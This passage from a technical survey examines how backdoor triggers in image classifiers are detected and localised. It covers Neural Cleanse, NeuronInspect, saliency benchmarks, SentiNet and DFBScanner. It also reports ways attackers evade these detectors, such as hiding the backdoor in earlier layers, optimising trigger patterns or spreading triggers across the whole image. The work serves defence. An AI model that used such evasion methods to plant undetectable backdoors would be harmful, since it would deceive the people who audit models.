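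All six backdoored models tested had an index above 3, and their six clean counterparts were all below 2. The test was less precise at identifying the target class. On a face recognition model with 1,283 classes, it flagged the correct class along with 23 others.

The recovered pattern can differ a lot from the attacker's trigger, because the search finds the smallest pattern that activates the backdoor. On traffic signs, the two were similar: the recovered mask had a size of 14.7, compared with 16 for the real trigger, and appeared in the same place. On a face recogniser with a trojan trigger, the recovered mask had a size of 311, compared with 3,481 for the real trigger, and lay elsewhere in the image, but it worked just as well. The recovered pattern is still enough to expose the target class.

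Optimising a pattern for every class is slow. The face recogniser with 1,283 classes took 5.2 hours, and Wang and colleagues estimate up to 17 days for the larger trojan models. They cut the 5.2 hours to 1.3 by stopping each search early and finishing only the most suspicious classes. The outlier test also needs most classes to be clean, because no class stands out if an attacker makes every class a target.

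### One heatmap per class

*NeuronInspect* (Huang, Alzantot and Srivastava, 2019) skips the search and computes heatmaps from clean images. For each image, it makes one input-gradient map per output class, including the classes the image doesn't belong to, and then compares the classes.

They change the ordinary gradient map in two ways. First, they replace the softmax at the end of the network, which turns scores into probabilities, with a linear output. Differentiating the probability $p_t$ of class $t$ gives

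$$\frac{\partial p_t}{\partial x} = p_t\Big(\frac{\partial S_t}{\partial x} - \sum_k p_k\frac{\partial S_k}{\partial x}\Big)$$

On a clean stop sign, $p_t$ for an unrelated target class might be 0.0001, which would shrink the map's values to almost zero. The sum also mixes in the gradients of the other classes, which is the reason Huang and colleagues give for switching to a linear output. The map then shows the gradient of $S_t$ alone.

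Second, they set negative gradients to zero during the backward pass, much as guided backpropagation does, and call the result "rectified saliency". This keeps only the pixels that increase the class score.

Three numbers summarise the resulting maps $M_1, \dots, M_k$ for a class:

$$f_{\text{sparse}} = \sum_{i,j}|M_{ij}|, \qquad f_{\text{smooth}} = \|\nabla^2 M\|_1, \qquad f_{\text{persist}} = \|T(M_1)\oplus\dots\oplus T(M_k)\|_1$$

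The first is the total brightness of the map. The second applies a Laplacian filter, which responds wherever a pixel differs from its neighbours, so scattered specks give a high value. In the third, $T$ thresholds each map into zeros and ones, and the exclusive-or $\oplus$ of two such maps is 1 where exactly one map is 1.

Huang and colleagues expect all three numbers to be lowest for the target class, because its maps should show only the trigger's location, in one piece and in the same place on every image. They call the target's map the "least sparse", but a low $f_{\text{sparse}}$ means that little of the map is bright, which most readers would call sparse. The measure also can't distinguish a small bright area from a large faint one, since four pixels at 1 and 400 pixels at 0.01 both add up to 4.

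The persistence formula works for two maps, where it counts the pixels on which they disagree. With more than two, exclusive-or gives 1 wherever an odd number of maps highlight the pixel. With three maps, a pixel highlighted in all three therefore counts as a disagreement when it should count as agreement. An even number of maps avoids this error, but a pixel highlighted in two of four maps then counts as agreement.

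The final score is a weighted sum of the three, with weights of 1, 1 and 10 for traffic signs and 0.1, 1 and 1 for handwritten digits. The outlier test is the one from Neural Cleanse, again with a threshold of 2 and counting only unusually low scores as outliers.

On digits, the clean model had an anomaly index of 1.77. Four backdoored models, with triggers from a single pixel to 4 by 4 pixels, had indices between 3.64 and 6.67, and the test identified the right class each time. Huang and colleagues also trained 20 backdoored models on German traffic signs, one for each combination of two trigger patterns, two positions and five sizes, and ran Neural Cleanse on them too.

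| Trigger size | Neural Cleanse: index | Only the target flagged | NeuronInspect: index | Only the target flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 × 6 | 2.43–2.82 | 3 of 4 | 3.04–3.21 | 4 of 4 |
| 8 × 8 | 2.59–2.97 | 4 of 4 | 3.75–4.03 | 4 of 4 |
| 10 × 10 | 2.11–2.88 | 4 of 4 | 3.79–4.02 | 4 of 4 |
| 12 × 12 | 1.77–2.44 | 0 of 4 | 3.67–3.80 | 4 of 4 |
| 14 × 14 | 1.42–1.89 | 0 of 4 | 3.54–3.66 | 4 of 4 |

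Neural Cleanse fails on the large triggers because its test relies on the trigger being much smaller than the patterns needed for other classes. NeuronInspect uses heatmaps and doesn't reconstruct the trigger, so size matters less. It was also about ten times faster, taking 54 seconds for the 43 traffic-sign classes, compared with 557 seconds for Neural Cleanse. With a faint pattern laid over the whole image, NeuronInspect's index fell to 2.24, just enough for detection, while Neural Cleanse reached 1.44 and missed the backdoor.

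These experiments were small, though, with one clean model per dataset. That is very little evidence about the false alarm rate, and the clean digits model was not far below the threshold. Huang and colleagues also tried each feature separately on one backdoored traffic-sign model. Brightness alone gave an index of 1.73 and smoothness 1.36, so neither detected anything. Persistence alone gave 2.9 and flagged the target class along with two non-target classes. So much of the signal in that model came from persistence, the feature with the large weight. A defender with another dataset would have to choose new weights, perhaps without a backdoored model to test them on.

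The defender also gets less from a positive result, since NeuronInspect returns only the name of a class and no trigger pattern.

### Why a clean image might show an absent trigger

It is odd that this works at all, since none of the images contains the trigger. A simple model shows what has to be true. Let the target score be an ordinary part $g$ plus a trigger detector,

$$S_t(x) = g(x) + a\,\varphi(u\cdot x - b)$$

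where $u$ has large entries only at the trigger's pixels, so that $u\cdot x$ measures how well the image matches the trigger. The threshold is $b$, the strength is $a$, and $\varphi$ describes how the detector responds. The gradient is

$$\frac{\partial S_t}{\partial x} = \frac{\partial g}{\partial x} + a\,\varphi'(u\cdot x - b)\,u$$

The vector $u$ is the same for every image, so if the slope $\varphi'$ is above zero on clean images, the second term adds the trigger's shape in the same place on every map. NeuronInspect looks for this compact, persistent trace. The slope is above zero when the detector responds gradually, so that even a slight match raises the target score a little. The second term must also be large enough to show up against $\partial g/\partial x$, which varies from image to image.

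If the detector is a ReLU, its slope is zero whenever the match is below the threshold, so the gradient on a clean image shows no trace of the trigger. The clearest case is a trigger whose pixels matter only in combination. Such a detector can survive training because, even if it stays off on all clean images, the network can still give the target label a high score when the trigger is present and classify correctly when it is absent. Gu and colleagues found trigger neurons of this kind in their traffic-sign models.

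Two networks can have the same scores and gradients at every clean image a defender owns and still differ once a trigger appears, so no gradient map computed at those images can tell them apart. NeuronInspect's results suggest that ordinary poisoning with a fixed patch tends to leave a gradual response, but this comes from how those networks were trained and is not guaranteed.

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Defending against Backdoor Attack on Deep Neural Networks*, give an example in which saliency maps of a clean image showed no clear trace of the backdoor. They computed Grad-CAM maps for a clean and a backdoored traffic-sign network. In the backdoored network, a clean image produced little response for either its true class or the target class. When they added the trigger, the map for the target class highlighted the trigger. Adding a pattern recovered with the method of Wang and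 colleagues had the same effect.

This is consistent with Huang and colleagues' results, because a feature that is inactive on a clean image adds nothing to a Grad-CAM map, whatever its gradient. The evidence is also limited to a visual comparison on one backdoored network. But it does mean that a defender who switches attribution methods cannot assume the trace will still appear.

Even when the trace exists, the features depend on the trigger being compact and fixed in place. The maps would not be persistent if the trigger's position varied with the input, or sparse if the trigger were spread thinly across the image. The faint whole-image pattern had the lowest index among the backdoored models, 2.24, which fits this explanation.

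### Building a map that belongs to no image

*Rethinking interpretation* (Akhtar and Jalwana, 2023) presents input-agnostic saliency mapping, which builds one picture per class to show what the network associates with that class in general, rather than in a particular clean image.

The picture $\nu$ starts out black. In each round, the method draws 128 sample images, subtracts $\nu$ from them and computes the gradient of the loss for the chosen class. Averaging over the samples cancels what is peculiar to each image and keeps what moves all of them towards the class. The method turns this average into a step, adds it to $\nu$ or subtracts it, whichever sends the samples to the class more often, and then limits the picture's overall size:

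$$\nu \leftarrow \nu\cdot\min\Big(1, \frac{\eta}{\|\nu\|_2}\Big), \qquad \eta = 30$$

This limit keeps a few pixels from growing until they produce the whole effect alone, so many pixels have to contribute and recognisable shapes emerge. After 650 rounds, a refinement step uses the network's activations to suppress noise, and the whole cycle runs twice.

Akhtar and Jalwana trained three backdoored image classifiers on ImageNet. Each model's maps for the target class contained a visible trace of the trigger. One model labelled any picture with a Nike logo as a castle, and its maps for "castle" included recognisable pieces of the logo.

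The method is closer to trigger inversion than to a heatmap. It accumulates a pattern that pushes images towards a class, so the search can reach inputs to which a trigger detector responds. But the search follows gradients, which won't lead it to the trigger if the detector's response is flat all along the way.

Akhtar and Jalwana only demonstrate the method as a detector. They knew which class to inspect, and they give no detection rate and no rule for deciding when a shape is a trigger. A buyer would have to check every class, and at about 19 minutes per map, the 1,000 ImageNet classes would take roughly 13 days. They also state that their study does not cover invisible triggers. A person inspecting the maps would probably not recognise one.

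### Detectors from 2025 and 2026

Attackers have moved from patches to warped images, altered colours and triggers that a second network generates. In *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training*, Jia, Wyllie and colleagues (2025) group NeuronInspect and Neural Cleanse among defences that assume what a backdoor looks like, and say some of these defences are out of date against such attacks. They also found that a malicious trainer could get a backdoor past Neural Cleanse by changing an ordinary training setting.

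*Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* (Yu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) measures the decline of trigger inversion on a benchmark of 1,200 backdoored and 210 clean image classifiers. Yu and colleagues re-tuned Neural Cleanse's threshold for each combination of network type and dataset, so an outdated threshold does not explain its results. The table also includes FeatureRE, which searches for triggers in the network's internal features; BARBIE, a 2025 detector that needs no data; and their own detector, DFBScanner. Each cell gives the share of backdoored models detected, then the share of clean models wrongly flagged.

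| Detector | Digits | CIFAR10 | Traffic signs | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 100% / 0% | 52.8% / 18.2% | 54.2% / 12.8% | 69.6% / 15.9% |
| FeatureRE | 75.0% / 0% | 26.7% / 13.6% | 37.1% / 14.1% | 69.3% / 15.9% |
| BARBIE | 95.0% / 15.0% | 86.2% / 62.3% | 86.7% / 61.5% | 92.1% / 68.2% |
| DFBScanner | 100% / 0% | 88.3% / 1.5% | 99.0% / 0% | 97.9% / 2.3% |

The digit models had only visible patches as triggers, which is why Neural Cleanse does so well on them. Some of the models in the other columns had less visible triggers. The comparison does not include NeuronInspect.

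DFBScanner uses neither images nor heatmaps. It reads the weights of the final layer, where each class $i$ has a weight vector $w_i$ and a bias $b_i$, and the score of an image with features $h$ is $w_i\cdot h + b_i$. If the trigger changes the features by $\delta$, the target class $t$ beats another class $j$ by

$$(w_t - w_j)\cdot h + (w_t - w_j)\cdot\delta + (b_t - b_j)$$

For a triggered image of class $j$, the first term favours $j$, so the other two must outweigh it. Training aligns $w_t$ with $\delta$, raises $b_t$, or does both. These changes are in the weights whatever the input, so the detector doesn't need the backdoor to leave a trace when the network processes a clean image. DFBScanner computes up to 62 statistics per class, such as the average weight and the length of the weight vector, and compares this profile with those of known clean models. This takes about a millisecond.

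This speed depends on calibrating the detector beforehand, which Yu and colleagues did with 160 clean and 864 backdoored models of the same architectures. When they left a random half of the attacks out of the calibration, it still detected between 88% and 100% of backdoored models, depending on the dataset. An informed attacker can reduce detection further by putting the whole backdoor in earlier layers and keeping the final layer ordinary. Detection then fell to 11.7% on CIFAR10 and 2.5% on traffic signs, although the attack success rate also dropped by 8 to 9 percentage points.

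Other detectors learn the difference between clean and backdoored models from examples. They feed a fixed set of queries into a model and classify it by its output probabilities alone. Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *ARCGEN*, found that two earlier detectors of this type did not carry over to new architectures. The chance that each detector ranked a backdoored traffic-sign model above a clean one, where guessing gives 0.5, was above 0.91 for a simple network of the type used in training but below 0.54 for MobileNetV2, which was not used in training. ArcGen adds layers that remove architectural differences from the outputs, and it improved detection on unfamiliar architectures by up to 42.5% in tests with 16,896 models.

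Jia and colleagues check the training rather than the finished model. A client divides the training into short stretches, sends some of them to several cloud providers, and measures how far apart the returned models are. Honest providers return similar models, which differ only because of randomness in training, while a provider that is also training in a backdoor returns a model further from the honest ones. When half of the providers were malicious, the method identified 99.6% of them. It requires providers who do not collude and a client who commissions the training, so it can't help someone who downloads a finished model.

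## How accurately attribution methods locate a known trigger

SentiNet and Februus can only remove or transplant a trigger that the heatmap covers. Heatmaps are hard to check for most predictions because nobody knows which pixels the network used. A person can judge whether the map looks sensible, but the network may rely on background that a person would ignore. Covering the highlighted pixels and measuring the drop in the network's score for the predicted class is more objective, but the score may drop only because the covered image is unusual. An experimenter who plants a trigger knows where it is and that it changed the prediction, so they can measure the map's accuracy against the trigger's location.

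In 2020, Lin and colleagues used planted triggers to compare seven attribution methods. In one of their examples, a yellow square in the corner made a network classify a photograph of a harvester as a tench, a kind of fish. The saliency map highlighted some hay instead of the square, even though the square was easy to see.

### Overlap and recovery

Lin and colleagues planted backdoors in 36 ImageNet classifiers based on VGG-16, ResNet-50 and AlexNet. Half of the models had one target class and a square trigger with sides of 20, 40 or 60 pixels, placed in the bottom right corner or at random. The other half had eight target classes, with triggers that differed in texture, colour or shape. They tested the methods on 100 ImageNet photographs and counted only triggered images that fooled the model.

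To turn a map into a region, an edge-detection algorithm outlines the bright areas, and the smallest rectangle around all the outlines becomes the detected box $B'$. If $B$ is the box around the real trigger, the overlap is the intersection over union,

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|B\cap B'|}{|B\cup B'|}$$

which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 if the boxes don't touch. The second measure is an intervention. Lin and colleagues replace everything inside the detected box with the pixels of the original photograph, which gives a recovered image $\hat{x}$, and run the model $f$ again. The recovery rate is the share of the $N$ recovered images that get their true label $y$:

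$$\text{RR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big[f(\hat{x}_i)=y_i\big]$$

These are the results for VGG-16 with the trigger in the corner:

| Method | IoU, 20 × 20 | Recovery, 20 × 20 | IoU, 60 × 60 | Recovery, 60 × 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 0.54 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.66 | 0.88 | 0.28 | 0.36 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.26 | 0.63 | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.63 | 0.88 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
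| Occlusion | 0.44 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.45 |
| Feature ablation | 0.42 | 0.94 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| LIME | 0.56 | 0.98 | 0.43 | 0.60 |

On the small trigger, guided backpropagation had the best overlap, but LIME and feature ablation restored more predictions. The two measures can disagree because they penalise different mistakes. A 50 by 50 pixel box that contains the whole 20 by 20 trigger has an IoU of only $400/2500 = 0.16$, yet replacing its contents removes the trigger. A 16 by 16 pixel box inside the trigger has an IoU of $256/400 = 0.64$ but leaves 36% of the trigger in the image, which may be enough to activate the backdoor.

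Grad-CAM sometimes highlighted too much of the image and sometimes too little of the trigger. On ResNet-50 with the small corner trigger, its IoU was 0.16 and its recovery rate 1.00, because the highlighted region covered the trigger and much else. On VGG-16 and AlexNet, it often highlighted only a small area inside the trigger, and with a 40 by 40 corner trigger on VGG-16 it restored only 13% of predictions. Februus deletes whatever Grad-CAM highlights, so it could work on one network and fail on another with the same trigger.

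A high recovery rate is weak evidence of accuracy by itself. A box around the entire image would restore the whole original and score 1.00, but its IoU for the small trigger would be 0.008. One rectangle has to enclose every outline, so a stray speck in the opposite corner is enough to produce such a box. Lin and colleagues also counted the pixels that still differed from the original after recovery, but of these three measures, only the IoU penalises an oversized box.

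This affects the paper's main conclusion that, of the seven methods, only LIME can uncover the whole trigger. LIME had the best recovery rate on 8 of the 18 single-target models and 14 of the 18 multi-target ones. But for corner triggers that differed in shape, its recovery rate was 1.00 on all three networks with an IoU of only 0.17 or 0.18, which suggests that its boxes were much larger than the trigger. On the 60 by 60 corner trigger in the table, LIME restored only 60% of predictions.

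A few of the other figures seem to have been calculated from only a handful of images. For one multi-target VGG-16 model, all seven recovery rates are multiples of 0.25, and for its ResNet-50 counterpart, they are all multiples of one seventh.

### Size, position and network

Larger triggers are easier to see but were often harder to remove. On VGG-16, the input gradient highlighted only the edges of a large corner trigger, so most of the patch remained and still caused the misclassification. But on AlexNet, with triggers at random positions, the input gradient located larger triggers more accurately. Its IoU rose from 0.57 for the smallest trigger to 0.74 for the largest, and recovery rose from 0.88 to 0.98.

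The trigger's position also mattered, because occlusion and feature ablation both divide the image along a fixed grid. A trigger in the corner may line up with the grid, whereas one at a random position can fall across several cells, none of which contains enough of it. With the 60 by 60 trigger on VGG-16, occlusion restored 45% of predictions when the trigger was in the corner and 9% when it was at a random position. Guided Grad-CAM did better at random positions, restoring 91% of predictions compared with 37% in the corner. A defender who doesn't know where the trigger is can't use these results to choose between the two methods.

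The methods that repeatedly alter the input were also slower. The slowest combination was feature ablation on VGG-16, which took more than 75 seconds per map. Lin and colleagues ran every method with its default settings and note that other settings could give better results.

### Scoring individual pixels

Yang and colleagues published a second benchmark, BackX, in 2024 and later revised it. They object that the earlier benchmark cannot guarantee that the trigger alone changes the prediction. For example, if a solid patch covers a dog's head, restoring the original pixels removes the trigger but also brings back the head, and either could explain why the label "dog" returns. They also consider the ratio between two regions too insensitive, since quite different maps can produce the same box.

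BackX mainly uses a half-transparent watermark as its trigger, so the picture underneath remains visible. Yang and colleagues expect the network to learn to respond to the watermark itself, because it overlaps with different content in each training image. This trigger succeeded on all triggered test images from CIFAR10 and German traffic signs, and on 99.8% of those from ImageNet.

The recovery procedure works pixel by pixel. An attribution method scores every pixel of the triggered image $x'$ for the target class. A mask $m_k$ is 1 at the $k$ percent of pixels with the highest scores and 0 elsewhere, and those pixels get back their values from the clean image $x$:

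$$\hat{x} = (1-m_k)\cdot x' + m_k\cdot x$$

Yang and colleagues then measure how often the attack still succeeds on $\hat{x}$. Fixing $k$ prevents a method from scoring well just by marking a larger area than its competitors. They also compute trigger recall, the share of the trigger's pixels that the mask covers. If $m^*$ marks the true trigger,

$$\text{TR} = \frac{|m_k\cap m^*|}{|m^*|}$$

Suppose a trigger covers 100 of 1,000 pixels. If 70 of the 100 highest-scoring pixels lie on it, the recall is 0.7. The precision, which is the share of marked pixels that belong to the trigger, is also 0.7, because the number of marked pixels equals the number of trigger pixels. Marking 300 pixels might raise the recall to 0.9, but the precision would then be $90/300 = 0.3$. Random scores would give an average recall of 0.1 with 100 marked pixels and 0.3 with 300, so recall means little without $k$,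 the number of marked pixels.

A further test looks at the scores behind the prediction. For the target class $t$ and the true class $y$, it computes

$$r_t = \frac{S_t(\hat{x})-S_t(x)}{S_t(x')-S_t(x)}, \qquad r_y = \frac{S_y(\hat{x})-S_y(x')}{S_y(x)-S_y(x')}$$

Here $r_t$ is the share of the trigger's effect on the target score that remains after recovery, and $r_y$ is the share of the true class's lost score that has returned. If the trigger raises the target score from 1 to 11 and recovery lowers it to 3, then $r_t = 2/10 = 0.2$. If the true class's score fell from 9 to 5 and is now back at 6, then $r_y = 1/4 = 0.25$. Recovery has then removed 80% of the trigger's effect on the target score but restored only 25% of what the true class lost.

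Yang and colleagues included $r_y$ because some attribution methods use techniques from adversarial attacks, and such a method might pick pixels that disrupt the target class without finding the trigger. All nine methods they tested were better at lowering the target class's score than at restoring the true class's.

### Which methods did best

The nine methods fall into three families. Grad-CAM and FullGrad enlarge coarse internal maps, and FullGrad also adds the gradients of the network's bias terms. The input gradient, SmoothGrad and Guided Grad-CAM score individual pixels. The rest are integrated gradients and three variants that replace its single baseline with perturbed inputs (IG-Uniform), training images (LPI) or images altered to resemble particular classes (AGI). Yang and colleagues left out LIME and occlusion as unreliable and computationally demanding. Lin and colleagues did not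 test integrated gradients, so neither benchmark compares it with LIME.

Before ranking the methods, Yang and colleagues tested whether to use signed scores or their absolute values. The choice made little difference to Grad-CAM, but the three gradient-based methods consistently did better with absolute values. The derivative at a dark trigger pixel may be strongly negative, because brightening the pixel would weaken the trigger. A signed ranking then puts the pixel near the bottom, even though the target score depends on it. Integrated gradients multiplies each gradient by the pixel's difference from the baseline, which partly corrects for this. The methods in its family benefited less from absolute values on darker images, which are closer to a black baseline.

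Accuracy also depended on whether the methods explained the raw class score or the probability. Gradient-based and integration-based methods located triggers better from raw scores, while Grad-CAM and FullGrad did better with probabilities. The differences shrank as the number of classes grew. According to the paper's main text, the final ranking uses these settings, but an appendix lists probabilities for the integration-based methods, so it is unclear which setting produced those methods' results.

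With the half-transparent trigger, gradient-based and integration-based methods generally beat Grad-CAM and FullGrad. Gradient-based methods were best on CIFAR10 and integration-based methods were best on traffic signs, but integration-based methods were more consistent across datasets. SmoothGrad and AGI were best at identifying the most important pixels, though AGI was unstable because it chooses classes at random for its baselines. The scores of Grad-CAM, FullGrad and the input gradient also varied with the network architecture, which is consistent with Grad-CAM's uneven results in the 2020 benchmark.

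The two benchmarks also produced consistent results for Guided Grad-CAM. Lin and colleagues found that its IoU was on average 73% higher than Grad-CAM's, and Yang and colleagues found a clear improvement on all three datasets. Guided Grad-CAM therefore seems to improve on the coarse heatmap with little extra computation.

Surprisingly, more visible triggers were not easier to locate. When Yang and colleagues made the watermark more opaque, trigger recall did not rise, and attacks sometimes survived recovery more often. They suggest that a clear trigger is easy to learn, so training does not have to tune the weights finely to it. Varying the proportion of poisoned training images from 0.1% to 10% also had little effect.

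Another possible explanation is that the network needs only part of a clear trigger, just as the small pattern recovered by Neural Cleanse could replace a trojan trigger. A map that highlights only that part would correctly show what the network uses but would have low recall, because the benchmark counts every pixel the attacker added. This explanation would also fit the surviving attacks in BackX, since the part of a strong trigger that remains after recovery may still activate the backdoor.

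BackX also includes an invisible trigger that a second network generates for each image. On CIFAR10 and traffic signs, restoring the pixels identified by fine-grained methods stopped the attack, and even Grad-CAM was competitive. Yang and colleagues therefore conclude that invisible triggers do not necessarily make defence harder. They recommend that defenders either use fine-grained methods that average over perturbed inputs, such as SmoothGrad, despite the extra computation, or combine Grad-CAM with a fine-grained map.

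The advice on methods is well supported, but the conclusion about invisible triggers is less so. Yang and colleagues dropped ImageNet from this test because the invisible trigger was so fragile on large images that restoring randomly chosen pixels disabled it. The same fragility may explain some of the success on smaller images. Recall can't show whether this is so, because when a trigger covers every pixel, any map has a recall of $k$ percent, even a random one.

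### Chest X-rays and other photographs

In *Explainability Matters*, Nwadike, Miyawaki and colleagues (2021) trained a network to recognise 14 diseases on a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays and planted a backdoor triggered by a black square. A square of 3 by 3 pixels in the centre of the image was enough for the attack to succeed almost every time.

On a clean X-ray, the Grad-CAM heatmap centred on the lungs. When the image contained the trigger, a black square near the sternum, the heatmap moved towards it. Computing Grad-CAM from a middle layer instead of the last one gave a tighter spot around the trigger. Both layers had grids of the same size, so resolution doesn't explain the difference. Nwadike and colleagues think that earlier layers represent simple patterns such as a black square more directly. If so, a defender could improve a heatmap by choosing an earlier layer, although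 the advantage was less noticeable later in training.

Nwadike and colleagues give only one example image as evidence, without an overlap score. A radiologist would also have to notice that the heatmap was in the wrong place, and the study did not include triggers placed where a doctor would expect signs of disease.

Abad, Tajalli and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, made a similar comparison on CIFAR10, using a black patch in the top left corner. The Grad-CAM heatmap moved to the patch in backdoored versions of GoogLeNet, ResNet and VGG, but the patch hardly changed the heatmap in clean versions, so the backdoor caused the movement, not the patch's conspicuousness. In AlexNet the heatmap spread over the whole image, which Abad and colleagues attribute to the backdoor working poorly in that network.

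A weak backdoor probably doesn't fully explain Grad-CAM's poor localization. In Lin and colleagues' models, the 60 by 60 corner trigger fooled AlexNet on 99% of images, yet Grad-CAM's IoU was only 0.18. Abad and colleagues judged their maps by eye in a single setting, so we can't tell from their result how often Grad-CAM finds the patch in the other three networks.

### From known triggers to unknown ones

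Scores on planted triggers are best read as an upper estimate of how well a defender would do against an unknown one. To find a trigger from its attribution map, the defender needs an input that contains it, a map that marks it, and some way to recognise the marked area as a trigger:

$$P(\text{found}) = P(\text{present})\cdot P(\text{marked}\mid\text{present})\cdot P(\text{recognised}\mid\text{marked, present})$$

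The benchmarks measure only how often an attribution map marks the trigger. To find a trigger, a defender must also have a triggered image and recognise the marked region as a trigger. If the defender has a triggered image in half of cases, the map marks 90% of triggers, and the defender recognises 80% of the marked triggers, the chance of finding one is $0.5\times 0.9\times 0.8 = 0.36$.

Neither benchmark measures false alarms on clean photographs, so a good score on either does not establish a detection rate. A defender still needs something like the transplant test to recognise a trigger.

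The middle factor is likely to be lower in practice. The recovery step in both benchmarks copies pixels from the clean original, whereas a defender has only the triggered image and must repaint the gap, as Februus does. When Yang and colleagues compared signed and absolute scores, they set $k$ to the true size of the trigger, which a defender doesn't know. They also tuned each method's settings on planted triggers.

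Better settings or methods could raise the scores, and recall may understate a map's accuracy if the network uses only part of the trigger, so the estimate is not a strict limit. But the benchmark triggers were not designed to escape attribution, and results can be much worse when an attacker tunes the trigger to do so.

Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Prompt Backdoors in Visual Prompt Learning*, tested SentiNet on a backdoor in a visual prompt rather than in the model itself. A visual prompt is a set of learned pixels that a user adds to every image to adapt a pre-trained model to a new task. In this study it was a frame 30 pixels wide. The pre-trained model is clean, but a malicious supplier can train the frame to work normally unless a trigger appears in the image. Huang and colleagues gave SentiNet 1,000 clean and 1,000 triggered images for each of four pre-trained models. As the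 trigger, they first used a fixed black-and-white patch in the corner, then a patch in the centre with a pattern optimised for the attack.

| Pre-trained model | Fixed triggers missed | Optimised triggers missed | Success rate of the optimised trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.0% | 37.1% | 61.6% |
| BiT-M | 8.3% | 63.8% | 96.4% |
| Instagram ResNeXt | 1.0% | 74.4% | 93.0% |
| CLIP | 35.2% | 99.7% | 99.9% |

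SentiNet also raised false alarms on 6.5% to 12.2% of clean images across the two tests. Huang and colleagues found that, for every fixed trigger SentiNet missed, Grad-CAM had failed to locate the trigger accurately. They attribute the failures on optimised triggers to the same problem. The patch's position changed along with its pattern, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the decline came from optimisation.

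On ResNet-50, the optimised trigger failed to fool the model on more than a third of images, so some of SentiNet's misses may be images on which the attack had not worked. Failed attacks can't explain the result for CLIP, a model trained on pairs of images and text, because the trigger almost always succeeded there and SentiNet still missed nearly all of it. STRIP, a detector that uses no heatmap, blends other pictures into the input and checks whether the prediction stays the same. It missed only 3.3% of the same kind of triggered images, because the trigger still dominated CLIP's predictions.

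## Triggers spread across the whole image

The optimised patches that SentiNet missed still occupied one spot in the image, so a more accurate heatmap could have revealed them. Other triggers make slight changes across much of the image, and any small region contains only a small part of the trigger.

A blended trigger is a faint picture laid over the photograph. Warping, which became known through the WaNet attack, shifts the image's contents by small distances that vary from place to place. A noise trigger is a layer of random grain. A frequency trigger changes the strength of some of the waves that add up to the image, which range from broad gradients to fine ripples. Each wave runs across the whole image, so changing one alters nearly every pixel. Abbasi and colleagues put blends and frequency changes in one category and warps in another, but all of them evade a search for a compact bright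 region.

Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues (2026), in *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints*, measured how much ten backdoor attacks change an image. Their figures give a rough idea of how widely each trigger is spread. If $d$ lists the changes to all the pixel values, then

$$\text{number of changed values} \;\geq\; \left(\frac{\|d\|_1}{\|d\|_2}\right)^2$$

where $\|d\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute changes and $\|d\|_2$ is the square root of the sum of their squares. For a trigger that changes $n$ values by the same amount $a$, these are $na$ and $a\sqrt{n}$, and the formula gives exactly $n$. Images in the CIFAR-10 collection have $32\times 32\times 3 = 3{,}072$ values, each between 0 and 1.

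| Trigger on CIFAR-10 | $\Vert d\Vert_1$ | $\Vert d\Vert_2$ | Values changed, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 13.2 | 2.84 | about 22 |
| Warping (WaNet) | 46.5 | 1.42 | about 1,070 |
| Blended picture | 230 | 4.92 | about 2,190 |
| Fewer colour levels (BppAttack) | 24.6 | 0.525 | about 2,200 |

The last column is approximate because the other two are averages over many images. Warping has a lower count than blending because shifting pixels within a plain area, such as a clear sky, changes nothing. Warping alters edges and textures, where the heatmap of a clean photograph also tends to be bright.

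A noise trigger does not even need a particular pattern. *NoiseAttack* (Miah, Icer and colleagues, 2024) describes a backdoor that responds to the strength of the noise. It affects images from only one class, and two noise strengths send them to two different target classes. The attack worked on 93% of triggered CIFAR-10 images with one common network, and on 86% of triggered images from 100 ImageNet classes.

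### How a strong trigger falls below the cutoff

Suppose a trigger adds 10 to the target class's logit (its raw score), spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a small image. Each value then contributes $10/3072 = 0.0033$. An object in the same image adds 3 to the logit through 100 values, or 0.03 each. Even a perfectly accurate attribution map gives the object's values about ten times as much attribution as the values around them.

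SentiNet keeps every value whose attribution is above 15% of the maximum. The object's values also contain part of the trigger, so the maximum is 0.0333 and the cutoff is 0.005. The 2,972 values outside the object each have an attribution of 0.0033, so they are removed. The mask therefore contains only the object, although the trigger contributed more than three times as much to the score.

Neither of the usual next steps works on this mask. Pasting the region onto clean images transfers only $100\times 0.0033 = 0.33$ of the trigger's 10 points, so the transplant test does not detect the trigger. Deleting the region and repainting it, as Februus does, removes the same 0.33 points, leaves 9.67, and destroys the object.

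Lowering the cutoff doesn't separate the trigger from the rest of the image, because the trigger has no outline. At cutoffs above about 10% of the maximum, the mask contains only the object, and below that it suddenly contains the whole image.

The map still contains evidence of the trigger, but only in the sum of its values. Integrated gradients distributes the full change in the score over the pixels, so the values outside the object add up to 9.67. Suppose each of these values has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.01, three times its share of that total. If the errors are independent, their sum has a standard deviation of only $0.01\times\sqrt{2972} = 0.55$, so the total of 9.67 stands out clearly. In a real network, errors at neighbouring pixels are correlated, so they cancel less well. A defender would also have to know how much the background of a clean image normally adds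 to the score, and a positive result would not show which change to the image was the trigger.

### What Grad-CAM does with an even signal

Grad-CAM can lose a distributed trigger in another way, because it works on a coarse grid and usually ends by rescaling the result. Take a layer with two feature maps. The first responds to the trigger equally in every cell, and the second responds to an object in the lower left:

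$$A^1 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A^2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 3 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

If their weights for the target class are 1 and 0.5, the heatmaps with and without the trigger are

$$L_{\text{triggered}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 2.5 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad L_{\text{clean}} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 1.5 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The trigger adds 4 to the total and the object adds 1.5. To display a heatmap, software commonly subtracts the smallest value and divides by the range, so that the colours run from 0 to 1. Both maps then become

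$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

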